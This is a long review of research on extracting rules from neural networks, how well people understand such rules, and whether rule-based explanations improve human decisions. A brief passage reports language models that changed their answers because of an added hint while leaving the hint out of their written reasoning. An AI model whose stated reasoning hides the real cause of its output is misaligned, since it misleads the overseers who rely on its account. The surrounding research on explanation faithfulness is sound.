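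The programs also describe what the model does, not just how to solve the task. One task was to decide which brackets could come next in a sequence. A model for brackets nested up to four deep learned to allow a closing bracket if there were more opening than closing brackets so far. Models for depths of 2 and 12 learned more complicated rules that gave the two types of bracket different weights, although the simpler rule would have been enough. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe an entire general-purpose language model, but think one might describe how such a model handles a particular task.

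### Rules that a model states about itself

One can also ask a language model what rule it used. The answer is usually readable, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may not describe the computation behind the earlier output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions because of an added hint, but did not mention the hint in their written reasoning. In the paper's own experiments, a Qwen model without special training had to predict how a hint would affect its answers. Its predictions were correct for 96.4 per cent of the answers that stayed the same and 10.3 per cent of those that changed.

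A stated rule is at least easy to test for fidelity, because anyone can apply it to new cases. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes a test of whether the rule GPT-4 states for classifying objects would produce GPT-4's own classifications. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a similar test on 20 sets of points on a plane. A model predicted the class of each point and stated its rule, and the researchers drew the boundary that the rule implied. For six sets, both the predictions and the rule fitted the data. For four, the predictions largely fitted but the rule did not, so the model cannot have been following its stated rule. For the other ten, neither fitted.

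A language model's stated explanations can still help predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models to make their statements match their behaviour. For example, a model that says it refuses requests involving discrimination should refuse them. This training targets fidelity, but does not by itself ensure that the stated rule identifies the cause of the behaviour. The model might refuse these requests because they contain a particular word, and its statement would still match its behaviour if every test request contained that word. To find out, a researcher would have to reword the requests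 without that word and see whether the model still refused.

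## Why can an explicit rule be hard to understand?

A reader may see every condition of a rule and still be unable to predict what the network will do with a new case. The rule may be too long, combine its conditions awkwardly, or refer to things the reader has no word for. Other rules are easy to apply but don't show why they should hold. The usual measure of comprehensibility, the number of rules and conditions, captures only the problem of length.

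Most of the experiments below used rules that researchers wrote themselves or took from simple programs, so they don't show how people cope with rules extracted from a large network. But because the researchers knew what followed from the rules, they could tell a reader's mistake from a mistake in the rule.

### The number of rules and conditions

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how many seconds each kind of complexity adds to a reader's response time. The rules described what an imaginary alien likes to eat or which medicines suit it, so nobody could answer from experience. Participants predicted what the rules would recommend, checked a recommendation against the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change the answer.

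Some rule sets introduced new concepts. A loan rule set, for example, might define a "reliable" applicant as one with a steady job and no missed payments, then either use that word in later rules or write out both conditions each time. The table gives the estimated time that each change added to a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
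| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

Each new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition could be due to chance in both settings, and the effects of lines and items were statistically clear in only one. Readers were faster when the rules spelled the concepts out than when they used names, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. Perhaps readers have to look up a name's definition on another line. These names were also new to the participants, and familiar ones might work better.

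None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think that they coped with harder rules by taking longer. When the researchers hurried participants in pilot tests, accuracy was much lower. The sample also favours capable readers. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the analysis, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues attribute many of these failures to haste, but some people may have found the rules too hard.

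Questions about a changed fact also took participants 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions and produced more wrong answers. A refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change has to answer this harder kind of question.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had 51 non-experts judge credit applications using a decision table, a decision tree or written rules. Participants did best with tables on a combination of accuracy, speed and confidence. Larger models made their answers less accurate, slower and less confident, although Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) note in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that this relationship was weaker in parts of the study.

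People can handle a moderately long list if they need only one rule at a time. *RuleMatrix* (2018) tested people on 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, extracted from a neural network that predicted diabetes. Using an interactive display, participants completed 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average and were mostly correct, but they slowed down when they had to compare several rules. For explanations that list concepts, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate with eight concepts or fewer, and the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16. ECLAIRE's rule set for recognising letters had 1,219 rules.

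### Negation, order and counting

Two rules can combine the same conditions in different ways. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) translated the same rules into eight logical forms and presented them as indented lists in plain English. The rules described simple agents that drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game. Some agents behaved sensibly and others badly, so participants could not rely on common sense. Each of the 25 participants answered 60 questions, such as whether a car would speed up in the situation shown.

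Participants answered 92.6 per cent of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds per question on average. Longer rules took more time and lowered confidence but did not reduce accuracy. However, Booth and colleagues had already dropped the two longest forms because people in the pilot studies refused to work through them.

In the experiment, writing a rule as a list of alternatives, each joining its conditions with "and", did not make participants more accurate, faster or more confident than other forms did, though researchers often assume this form is the easiest. The loan network's four rules have this form. Nesting did less harm than one might expect. Booth and colleagues' participants described a rule with four levels of nesting as slow or tedious but not especially hard.

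Negating a whole group of conditions reduced accuracy, although the effect was only just statistically significant. When asked which expressions were hard, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of". For instance, the loan network approves anyone to whom none of these applies: no steady job, missed payments, a large debt. This means "a steady job, no missed payments and no large debt", but the reader has to reverse each item, and reversing "no steady job" involves a double negative. Leandro's heart disease formula is similarly awkward, since it classifies a patient as diseased if neither of two descriptions fits.

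Readers can misunderstand even the word "and" in a rule. In everyday English, someone who invites "friends and colleagues" invites people who are either. A reader might therefore take "the network approves applicants with savings and a steady job" to cover applicants who have either, rather than only those who have both. Fürnkranz and colleagues used a quiz to screen participants in their experiments. For some groups, they added questions that people could answer correctly only by noticing that two conditions joined by "and" could never both be true. The quiz failure rate rose from 11 to 31 per cent for rules about cities, and from 13 to 44 per cent for rules about mushrooms.

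The order of the rules can hide conditions. The following list reproduces the loan network exactly if the reader stops at the first rule that applies:

1. If the applicant has a steady job, no missed payments and savings, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a large debt, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has a steady job and no missed payments, approve.
4. Otherwise, if the applicant has a steady job and savings, approve.
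5. Otherwise, if the applicant has no missed payments and savings, approve.
6. Otherwise, refuse.

The list has ten conditions, two fewer than the four unordered rules. But rule 3 is false when read alone, because the network refuses applicants with a job, no missed payments, no savings and a large debt. Rule 3 applies only if rules 1 and 2 do not, so it covers only applicants with a job, no missed payments, no savings and no large debt. The default rule at the end has no printed conditions, so explaining a refusal under it requires saying that none of the earlier rules applied. Booth and colleagues' participants found that expression the hardest.

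*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) compared rules from five learning programs in a survey of 70 undergraduates. Students were least accurate with the only program that produced an ordered list, and the paper suggests that the ordering was the cause. The programs also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that ordering makes rules harder to understand.

None of these experiments tested M-of-N rules. A rule such as "at least 3 of these 4 conditions" is easy to apply, because the reader only has to count, but it is harder to say what any one condition contributes. If having savings is one of the four conditions for approval, it changes the decision only if exactly two of the other three hold. Parity is an extreme case, because no single input favours either answer.

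### Conditions without usable names

The conditions themselves can also be hard to understand. Booth and colleagues used similar logical forms for all three topics, but the topic still affected accuracy, time and confidence. Seventeen participants found the hand game hardest, and some blamed the arithmetic or the effort of keeping track of left and right. The exact tree for recognising skin would be hard for a similar reason, because every condition is a weighted sum of three colours.

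People may be able to use a pattern they cannot put into words. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants predicted an AI's decisions about time series (measurements plotted over time). They saw highlighting of varying correctness and were also asked to describe the AI's rule. Fourteen participants stated the rule correctly when the highlighting was fully correct and 17 when it was 85 per cent correct, but only 4 and 2 did so at the two lower levels. Participants' ability to predict the decisions did not always match their ability to state the rule. Twenty-three participants mentioned only the highlighted regions and described no feature of the data. The paper suggests that such unfamiliar data are hard to describe in a few sentences.

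A familiar variable name can mislead readers more than no name would. Readers may misinterpret a rule containing J-Miner's variable "amazing", for example, because the variable was active for a hostile tweet. Even the name of an ordinary input can mislead. Suppose the loan network's "savings" input is 1 for any account with money in it. A reader who takes "savings" to mean several months' salary will confidently misapply the rule to many applicants. Training in logic does not prevent such errors. In experiments by Vinter and colleagues, computer scientists who had studied a formal language fell back on everyday reasoning when its statements referred to real things.

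Meaningful names also help less reliably than one would expect. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Schmid and colleagues in which people answered questions about a family tree using logical definitions of terms such as "grandfather". People did not consistently answer faster when the definitions used meaningful names rather than meaningless ones.

### From one case to every case

Someone who can apply a rule to one case may not know what it allows in general. Engineers who write formal specifications for robots need to know the latter. For example, a specification might require a robot to reach a goal within 30 steps and never come close to an opponent. Anyone checking it has to decide whether every route that satisfies it is acceptable.

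Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can check specifications written in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true at which times. They first reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such logic was interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people. In their own experiment, 62 people checked specifications for a game of capture the flag played on a grid. For each specification, participants decided whether every permitted plan wins, some permitted plan loses, or no plan can satisfy the specification.

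Average accuracy was 45 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

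Translating the symbols into English or drawing the specification as a tree did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either. The thirteen participants who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were highly confident, and about as confident when wrong as when right.

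Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up with 55 people, reported in *STL*, in which some participants had to work through examples. They had to draw three permitted routes that won before calling a specification valid, or one that lost before calling it invalid. One group also received feedback on whether each route satisfied the specification. Participants now had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

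| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, so the extra time brought no clear benefit. When a specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were especially likely to give routes that satisfied it. They had understood the rule well enough to follow it, but three winning routes don't show whether the other routes win. One participant imagined a robot trying to get caught, which is a better strategy because a single losing route is enough to show that a specification is invalid, just as a single counterexample refutes a rule about a network.

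A bank's auditor faces the same type of problem, although statements about time are harder than most extracted rules and a whole route is more complicated than a loan application. The auditor can check whether one applicant meets a rule in a few seconds, but finding out whether a set of 1,219 rules could ever approve someone who ought to be refused means considering every applicant the rules allow.

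### Rules that give no reason

Suppose a program states that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues use this example of a rule that anyone can apply but that fits nothing we know about the weather. They distinguish three properties of a rule or set of rules:

- It is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
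- It is more *justifiable* if it conflicts less with what the user already knows.
- It is more *plausible* if the user is more likely to accept it.

The weather rule is comprehensible but neither justifiable nor plausible. To understand it more fully, a reader would want to know why the day's number should matter, which the rule cannot explain.

Asking why a rule holds can mean asking about the world, such as why people with large debts repay less often, or about the network, such as which training examples led it to follow the rule. For a strange rule, only the second question may have an answer. For example, the anchor "What" was enough to make a network answer "dog". This rule is simple to apply but makes no sense as a rule about pictures. Someone who rejected it for that reason would miss a real fault in the network.

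People can also reject a rule for being too short. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules for this reason and preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which showed a weight for every fact about the patient. Short rules are often made to discriminate. For example, "has a trunk" is enough to pick out elephants among animals, but adding the size, grey skin and tusks gives a much better idea of what an elephant is.

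Fürnkranz and colleagues ran online experiments with 390 participants to find out whether people generally prefer short rules. In the first experiment, participants saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases with similar reliability, and chose the more plausible rule in each pair. The rules were about mushrooms, quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and films, which people know something about but usually not enough to tell whether a rule is true.

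Participants tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and cities, with correlations between length and preference of 0.37 and 0.20. For traffic and films, length made no clear difference. Part of the preference may come from misreading "and", since among people who passed the extra quiz questions, the correlation fell to 0.28 for mushrooms and disappeared for cities.

Another possible cause is the *conjunction fallacy*, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated with a description of a politically active woman called Linda. Of their participants, 85 per cent thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People seem to judge by resemblance, and adding "feminist" makes the bank teller resemble Linda more. An extra condition may similarly make a rule sound more like the thing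 it describes.

In three of the four subjects, people also preferred rules with at least one condition that seemed highly relevant, and a longer rule has more chances to contain one. When participants saw figures for the film rules, they favoured rules that were right more often but ignored how many films a rule covered. In one pair, one rule was right for 52 per cent of 995 films and the other for 53 per cent of 55, a difference that means almost nothing with so few films.

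Participants in these experiments never applied the rules, so the results show how convincing the rules were rather than how well people understood them. These can conflict when an explanation includes an unnecessary fact. If a loan applicant has four favourable facts, an explanation that lists all four may well sound more convincing than one that lists only the three that suffice, but the extra fact can mislead readers about the next applicant.

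### What counting conditions misses

The number of rules and conditions helps show which of two rule sets is easier to understand if both use the same form and vocabulary and the same people read them for the same purpose. Otherwise, the set with fewer rules and conditions can easily be the harder one to understand.

Rewriting a rule set with intermediate terms can make it much shorter without making it correspondingly easier to read. Fürnkranz and colleagues use parity for five inputs as an example. A flat list needs 16 rules with five conditions each. If rules may refer to the parity of the last two inputs, the last three, and so on, eight rules with two conditions each are enough. For the eight inputs in the DeepRED experiment, the same method replaces 1,024 conditions with 28. But it also introduces six new concepts, the kind of complexity that burdened readers most in the experiments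 by Lage and colleagues. Fürnkranz and colleagues believe that the structured version is much easier to understand but know of no psychological work that establishes this.

A short rule can also take a lot of work to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow a joke from Randall Munroe about directions to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. To follow them, a driver would need a list of presidents and some arithmetic at every junction.

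A reader often doesn't have to check every condition in a rule set. The loan network's four rules have three conditions each, and a reader can confirm an approval by finding one rule whose conditions all hold. Explaining a refusal takes more work because the reader must confirm that all four rules fail.

Experiments that change the content of an explanation separate the effect of length from other causes of difficulty. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) showed people examples of flowers, mushrooms and cacti with explanations. A typical explanation was that a cactus grows slowly because it is short and has many arms, few spines and certain other features. For some people, the researchers removed details that made no difference to the classification. For others, they merged such details, so that "lives in water"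 became "lives in water or mud". Participants then classified new examples without explanations.

Removing details made people answer faster, while merging them made people more accurate. Merging does not reduce the number of conditions and can add words. Merging probably helped because participants had to work out the general rule from only two examples per subject. Someone who reads an explanation that mentions only water cannot tell that mud would do just as well.

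How easily people understand a rule also depends on what they already know. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, described by Fürnkranz and colleagues, 100 students compared models of different sizes. They found larger models more comprehensible for data about employment, a subject they probably knew, and smaller models more comprehensible for data about contact lenses. The students judged comprehensibility themselves, so their preference for larger models may reflect how plausible the models seemed as much as how well they understood them.

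### Does an explanation have to be understood?

By Hempel's conditions, the digit network's 79,400 weights and its arithmetic explain its output. Philosophers who write about AI disagree about whether to accept this conclusion. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021) that a complex explanation is still an explanation, because making it longer or harder to follow does not break the connection between its premises and the output. They treat understanding as a separate matter, and use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that people understand better.

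Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), ties explanation to the understanding it produces, so whether something explains a network's output depends partly on the people who receive it. Bas van Fraassen held a similar view earlier, which Fürnkranz and colleagues contrast with Hempel's. On van Fraassen's view, an explanation answers a particular why-question, so different people may need different explanations of the same fact. For example, a doctor who asks why a patient caught a disease may want to know about the patient's medical condition, while the patient may want to know which habits were responsible.

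The exact tree for skin colour has eleven weighted sums per rule. According to Erasmus and colleagues' view, each rule explains the network's output even if nobody can follow it, but it still lacks an interpretation, which could be a simpler rule or a picture. Separating explanation from interpretation is useful in practice because the simpler rule can be checked against the exact one. The drawback is that, on this view, every network already has an explanation in its weights, so an applicant or a doctor learns nothing useful from hearing that a network can be explained.

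On Páez's view, a rule explains nothing until someone can follow it. The same rule might explain an output to an engineer but not to an applicant, though it could explain it to the applicant after some training. On this view, comprehension experiments help test whether a rule is an explanation. But it is hard to say what counts as understanding. If a feeling of understanding were enough, the most persuasive rule would be the best explanation, even if it were false or its readers misapplied it. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, the specialists were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

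Suppose a bank sends a refused applicant a correct rule made of eleven weighted sums. According to Erasmus and colleagues, the bank has explained the refusal but not interpreted it, whereas according to Páez, it has not explained the refusal to this applicant. Either way, the applicant cannot use the rule, and a proof that the rule is true of the network would not change that.

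## Do deductive explanations help people make better decisions?

A refused applicant needs only to understand the bank's rule, but a loan officer who sees the same rule next to a network's advice must also decide whether the advice is right. The officer can ignore the rule and decide from the application and the network's advice alone. Experiments in which people only answer questions about a rule therefore cannot show whether the rule would improve their decisions.

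### Four things an explanation can change

In these experiments, *understanding* means knowing what the AI will do or which facts it used. *Trust* is how much people say they would rely on the AI, usually given as a rating. *Agreement* is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice, and *correct decisions* are those that match the true answer.

Agreement and correct decisions are easy to confuse. Suppose a decision has two options and the AI is right in a share p of cases. People follow its advice in a share a of the cases where it is right and a share w of the cases where it is wrong. Then

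correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

A merely persuasive explanation might raise both a and w by 10 percentage points, which would change the share of correct decisions by 10 × (2p − 1) points. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, people gain 8 points without getting any better at judging its advice, and if it is right half the time, they gain nothing. To show that an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad, an experiment has to find that it widens the gap between a and w.

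Two papers from 2023 compare inductive, abductive and deductive explanations with no explanation. Cau and colleagues tested them on handwritten digits and online reviews, and *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues) tested them on stock trading. Two earlier papers compare a deductive style with only one other, examples. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged the fat content of meals, and in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), they received advice on insulin doses. The four papers did not all measure the same things.

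| Experiments | Understanding | Trust | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cau and colleagues, digits and reviews | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cau and colleagues, stocks | no | no | yes | yes |
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | predicting the AI, self-rating | self-rating | no | yes |
| van der Waa and colleagues, insulin | predicting the AI, naming the decisive fact, self-rating | no | yes | yes |

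Both papers by Cau and colleagues also report what they call reliance, for which participants ranked the case itself, the AI's prediction and the explanation by how much each had helped. In the stock experiment, the explanation came last. For digits, it came last when the network was right and second when it was wrong. For reviews, it came second throughout.

### Digits and reviews

In one experiment, 659 people each identified one digit, and in the other, 665 people each judged whether one review was good, average or bad. They saw the network's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in one of the three styles. The networks correctly classified about 99 per cent of test digits and 78 per cent of test reviews, but Cau and colleagues chose the cases so that half the predictions shown were wrong. They also sorted the cases by the network's uncertainty, which they measured by how much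 its outputs varied over 100 runs on the same input with some units switched off at random.

When the network was certain about a digit, people who saw a deductive explanation made fewer correct decisions than people who saw none. The difference was −1.17 in log-odds (p = .034 after correction for multiple comparisons), so their odds of a correct decision were about a third as high (e^(−1.17) ≈ 0.31). For example, if 80 per cent of people would be right without an explanation (odds of 4 to 1), about 55 per cent would be right with one (odds of 1.24 to 1).

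The regression table also contains a larger figure for deductive explanations, −1.949. This is an interaction, the difference between the effect when the network is certain and the effect when it is not, rather than the effect itself. The estimated effect was +0.779 for an uncertain network and therefore 0.779 − 1.949 = −1.170 for a certain one. The positive effect had a p-value of .048 before correction and is not among the differences that remained significant afterwards. There is thus some evidence that deductive explanations did harm when the network was certain, and no good evidence that they helped when it was uncertain.

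Examples harmed people's decisions more than deductive explanations did (−1.52), especially when the network was certain and wrong. Cau and colleagues suggest that showing people similar digits with the same label is a good way to convince them, even of a wrong answer. Deductive explanations seem to have worked differently, because they hardly changed how often people agreed with the network when it was certain. People may have followed the network more often when it was wrong and less often when it was right, or they may have rejected a wrong prediction and then chosen another wrong digit.

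The choice of digits may also explain the results. Cau and colleagues used only 24 digits and assigned different ones to each style, so when the network was certain, deductive explanations appeared on just four digits. People without explanations saw digits from all three styles' sets. If those four digits were hard to read, that would produce the same results. The p-value accounts for chance differences between participants, but not for an unlucky choice of digits.

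For reviews, no explanation style had a clear effect on whether people made correct decisions. When the network was uncertain, however, all three styles made people more likely to agree with it, and the deductive style multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.7. This is a problem because people most need to check the network's advice when it is uncertain. In both experiments, participants recognised the uncertainty in only about 22 per cent of the cases where it was high.

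People also took longer when they were given explanations. The digit task took an average of 103 seconds without an explanation and about 210 seconds with one, whatever the style. For reviews, the average rose from 99 seconds to between 247 and 274.

### Sentences and word lists

The explanations called deductive in these two experiments were not deductions. For digits, participants read a generated sentence that gave a cause but no rule, such as "it is represented as a straight line" for a 1. Readers had to supply the general rule that a figure consisting of one straight line is a 1.

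The explanation may not describe the digit in the image. Cau and colleagues wrote three sentences for each digit and trained a second network to choose one for each image, using features from the first network. The chosen sentence matched the first network's prediction 99.95 per cent of the time. If the first network mistook a 7 for a 1, the program would therefore almost certainly give a sentence about 1s, whether or not it fitted the image. Such a sentence justifies the prediction without showing how the network reached it.

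For reviews, the deductive explanations were three lists of ten words, one each for good, average and bad, with weights from LIME. Participants could not deduce anything from these lists, because they included no threshold and no general statement about other reviews. The abductive explanations for reviews also used LIME weights, but showed them as highlighting in the text. The two styles therefore differed largely in layout.

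Cau and colleagues acknowledge that the digit explanations may have been at a disadvantage against pictures because they were put into words, and they offer no practical advice based on the deductive results. The experiments show that adding a plausible sentence or a word list to a network's answer can fail to help and may do harm, but they don't show what effect a rule would have.

### Stock trading

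The stock experiment did use rules, which a program called CHIRPS extracted from the model. Each rule listed a few market indicators with a threshold for each, followed by a prediction that the price would rise or fall. Another column showed how much less reliable the rule would be without each condition. The model was a random forest, not a neural network, and Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino used lending laws to explain the same type of model. It was right about 71 per cent of the time on test data, but half of the predictions in the experiment were again wrong.

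The 184 participants had little or no trading experience. Each decided four times whether to buy or sell a stock and earned a 50 pence bonus for each correct decision. Cau and colleagues conclude that when the model was confident, deductive explanations (rules) and abductive explanations (highlighting) led to more correct decisions than examples did. Participants decided correctly 50.5 per cent of the time with rules, 52.5 per cent with highlighting and 43.0 per cent with examples, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

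The paper reports no direct test of rules against examples. The significant result for rules (an interaction of 0.980, p = .021) means that their effect, compared with no explanation, was more favourable when the model was confident than when it was not. There were about 92 decisions in each group, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is roughly

√(0.25/92 + 0.25/92) ≈ 0.074,

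or 7.4 percentage points. The gap between rules and examples was 7.5 points, which chance could easily produce.

Cau and colleagues also conclude that rules and highlighting encourage appropriate trust in a confident model. The table shows the percentage of the time that people followed right and wrong advice, calculated from the regression coefficients and agreement rates they report.

| Explanation | Confident model, right | Confident model, wrong | Unconfident model, right | Unconfident model, wrong |
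|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 63 | 46 | 37 |
| Examples | 39 | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| Highlighting | 46 | 41 | 33 | 52 |
| Rules | 55 | 54 | 39 | 55 |

People who saw rules followed a confident model equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the model was not confident, they followed its wrong advice more often than its right advice. Each percentage rests on fewer than 50 decisions, so most of these differences could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the rules helped anyone recognise a mistake. A later paper, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), cites the stock experiment as evidence that people over-rely on a confident but wrong AI more with examples than with rules, although the two figures in the table differ by only one percentage point (53 and 54 per cent).

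Rules compare well with no explanation mainly because people who got no explanation did so badly when the model was confident. In those cases, they followed 39 per cent of its right advice and 63 per cent of its wrong advice. This pattern is surprising, and it may come from the particular stocks and dates in the experiment.

Cau and colleagues' reason for the poor results with examples is more convincing than the results themselves. Each example in this task is another day's stock price and indicators, so three examples give the reader three more cases as difficult as the first, whereas a rule picks out the indicators that mattered. People can compare photographs or digits at a glance, and Cau and colleagues expect examples to work better for those than for stocks.

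### More trust, fewer corrections

Buçinca and colleagues found the clearest conflict between trust and performance. Participants looked at 24 pictures of meals and decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong for a quarter of the pictures. The 65 people who received explanations saw four pictures of similar meals for one half of the task and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised for the other half, which Buçinca and colleagues call a deductive explanation.

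| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The differences in trust and in the last row were statistically significant. Most participants also preferred the AI with the lists and found it more helpful. Yet participants accepted 52 per cent of the AI's wrong answers with the lists, compared with 37 per cent with examples. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

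People who saw explanations of either kind were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for people who saw only the AI's advice and 46 per cent for people without an AI. The explanations helped, but someone who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored 75 per cent.

In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers instead of making their own decisions. They were right 64 per cent of the time with both lists and examples, but this time they trusted the AI more with the examples and rated the lists as more mentally demanding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they prefer the easier kind, but when they are making a decision they can skip an explanation that looks like work and accept the answer. They may even think the AI is more competent because its explanations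 require more thought.

The format of the explanations may also have mattered. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. People can see the error when four pictures of fries appear next to a picture of churros, but with a list they have to check each name against the meal and know how fatty each food is.

These lists were not deductions either. They gave a cause, the ingredients, but not the amount of each ingredient on the plate or its fat content, which determine the total fat. One of 11 people who later talked through the task aloud noticed this, saying "you can see what it's detecting but not why".

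### A true rule and wrong advice

The insulin experiments come closest of these to testing real deduction. Van der Waa and colleagues invented an adviser that followed fixed rules, such as recommending a higher dose than usual after less than six hours' sleep. The explanations stated the rule that applied and what would have led to the opposite advice. They were accurate because the adviser consisted of these rules rather than a neural network. The participants did not have diabetes and imagined themselves as patients.

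The first experiment measured understanding. Forty-five people in three groups saw 18 situations, each with advice. One group also got rules, another got examples and the third got no explanation. They all then predicted the advice for 30 new situations and named the fact that would decide it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the decisive fact, though even the group without explanations got nearly 70 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. The rules group was not significantly better at predicting the advice. Someone who remembers that temperature mattered, but not the temperature at which the advice changes, can name the right fact and still predict the wrong advice.

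The group with rules also felt they understood the adviser better than the group without explanations did. Across all participants, this feeling was unrelated to how well they predicted the advice (correlation −0.007).

In the second experiment, 45 other people chose the doses themselves after 18 practice rounds with feedback. The advice they received was right two thirds of the time. Both rules and examples made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did. The effect of rules was barely significant (p = .049), and this analysis excluded one participant who had followed only a third of the advice. Excluding that participant changed the outcome. Neither kind of explanation led to significantly more correct decisions, but with only about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

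Even a rule that accurately explains an adviser's reasoning may not expose bad advice. Van der Waa and colleagues made their adviser err by giving it some wrong thresholds. In the experiment's world, more than 17 minutes of planned exercise called for a lower dose, but the adviser's rule said more than 20. For someone planning 18 minutes, the adviser applied its rule correctly and gave the wrong advice. The explanation was explicit, short, faithful and logically valid, but to see the mistake, a participant had to know that the true limit was 17, and could learn this only from the practice rounds.

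A loan officer is in the same position. The rule shows the network's standard, but the officer needs an independent standard to judge it by. If the network refuses applicants for an absurd reason, the rule can expose the problem because anyone who reads it knows enough to object. The rule helps much less when the network's threshold for debt is slightly too low.

Van der Waa and colleagues blame the lack of reasons in their explanations. The explanations stated which fact decided the advice but not why that fact should affect insulin, and several participants said this was missing. This is also the complaint about the weather rule for odd and even days. They left the question of whether adding reasons would improve decisions for later work.

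### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 179 people to decide on four loan applications, which were based on records from a Dutch financial institution. The AI was right about two of the four. Participants decided once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Guessing would give an average of 2 correct decisions out of 4. When the explanations were rules, the average went from 2.27 before the explanation to 2.23 after it, while confidence rose.

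Cau and Spano gave 288 people eight loan requests with examples, weighted facts, rules from Anchors, counterfactuals (changes that would reverse the AI's answer), only the AI's advice, or no AI help. The improvement in accuracy they report came from counterfactuals, even though participants found these less understandable. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people rely on it more and reduced their mental effort. How understandable or convincing people find an explanation is evidently not a reliable sign of whether it is useful.

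A counterfactual can also be stated as a range, which makes it more like a rule. "The prediction would be higher for any floor area between 90 and 110 square metres" covers many cases, while "the prediction would be higher at 95 square metres" covers one. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment on price estimates in which participants judged the true price better when they saw the AI's prediction with a range than with a single value or importance scores. The paper treats this as a measure of how well they understood the model, but a better estimate of the true price is also a better decision. This is the most encouraging result for rule-like explanations. But the ranges did not make participants significantly better at reproducing the AI's own estimates, and by the third block of the experiment, participants shown ranges chose the AI's judgment over their own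 more often than the control group did. The benefit may therefore have come partly from following a good model more closely.

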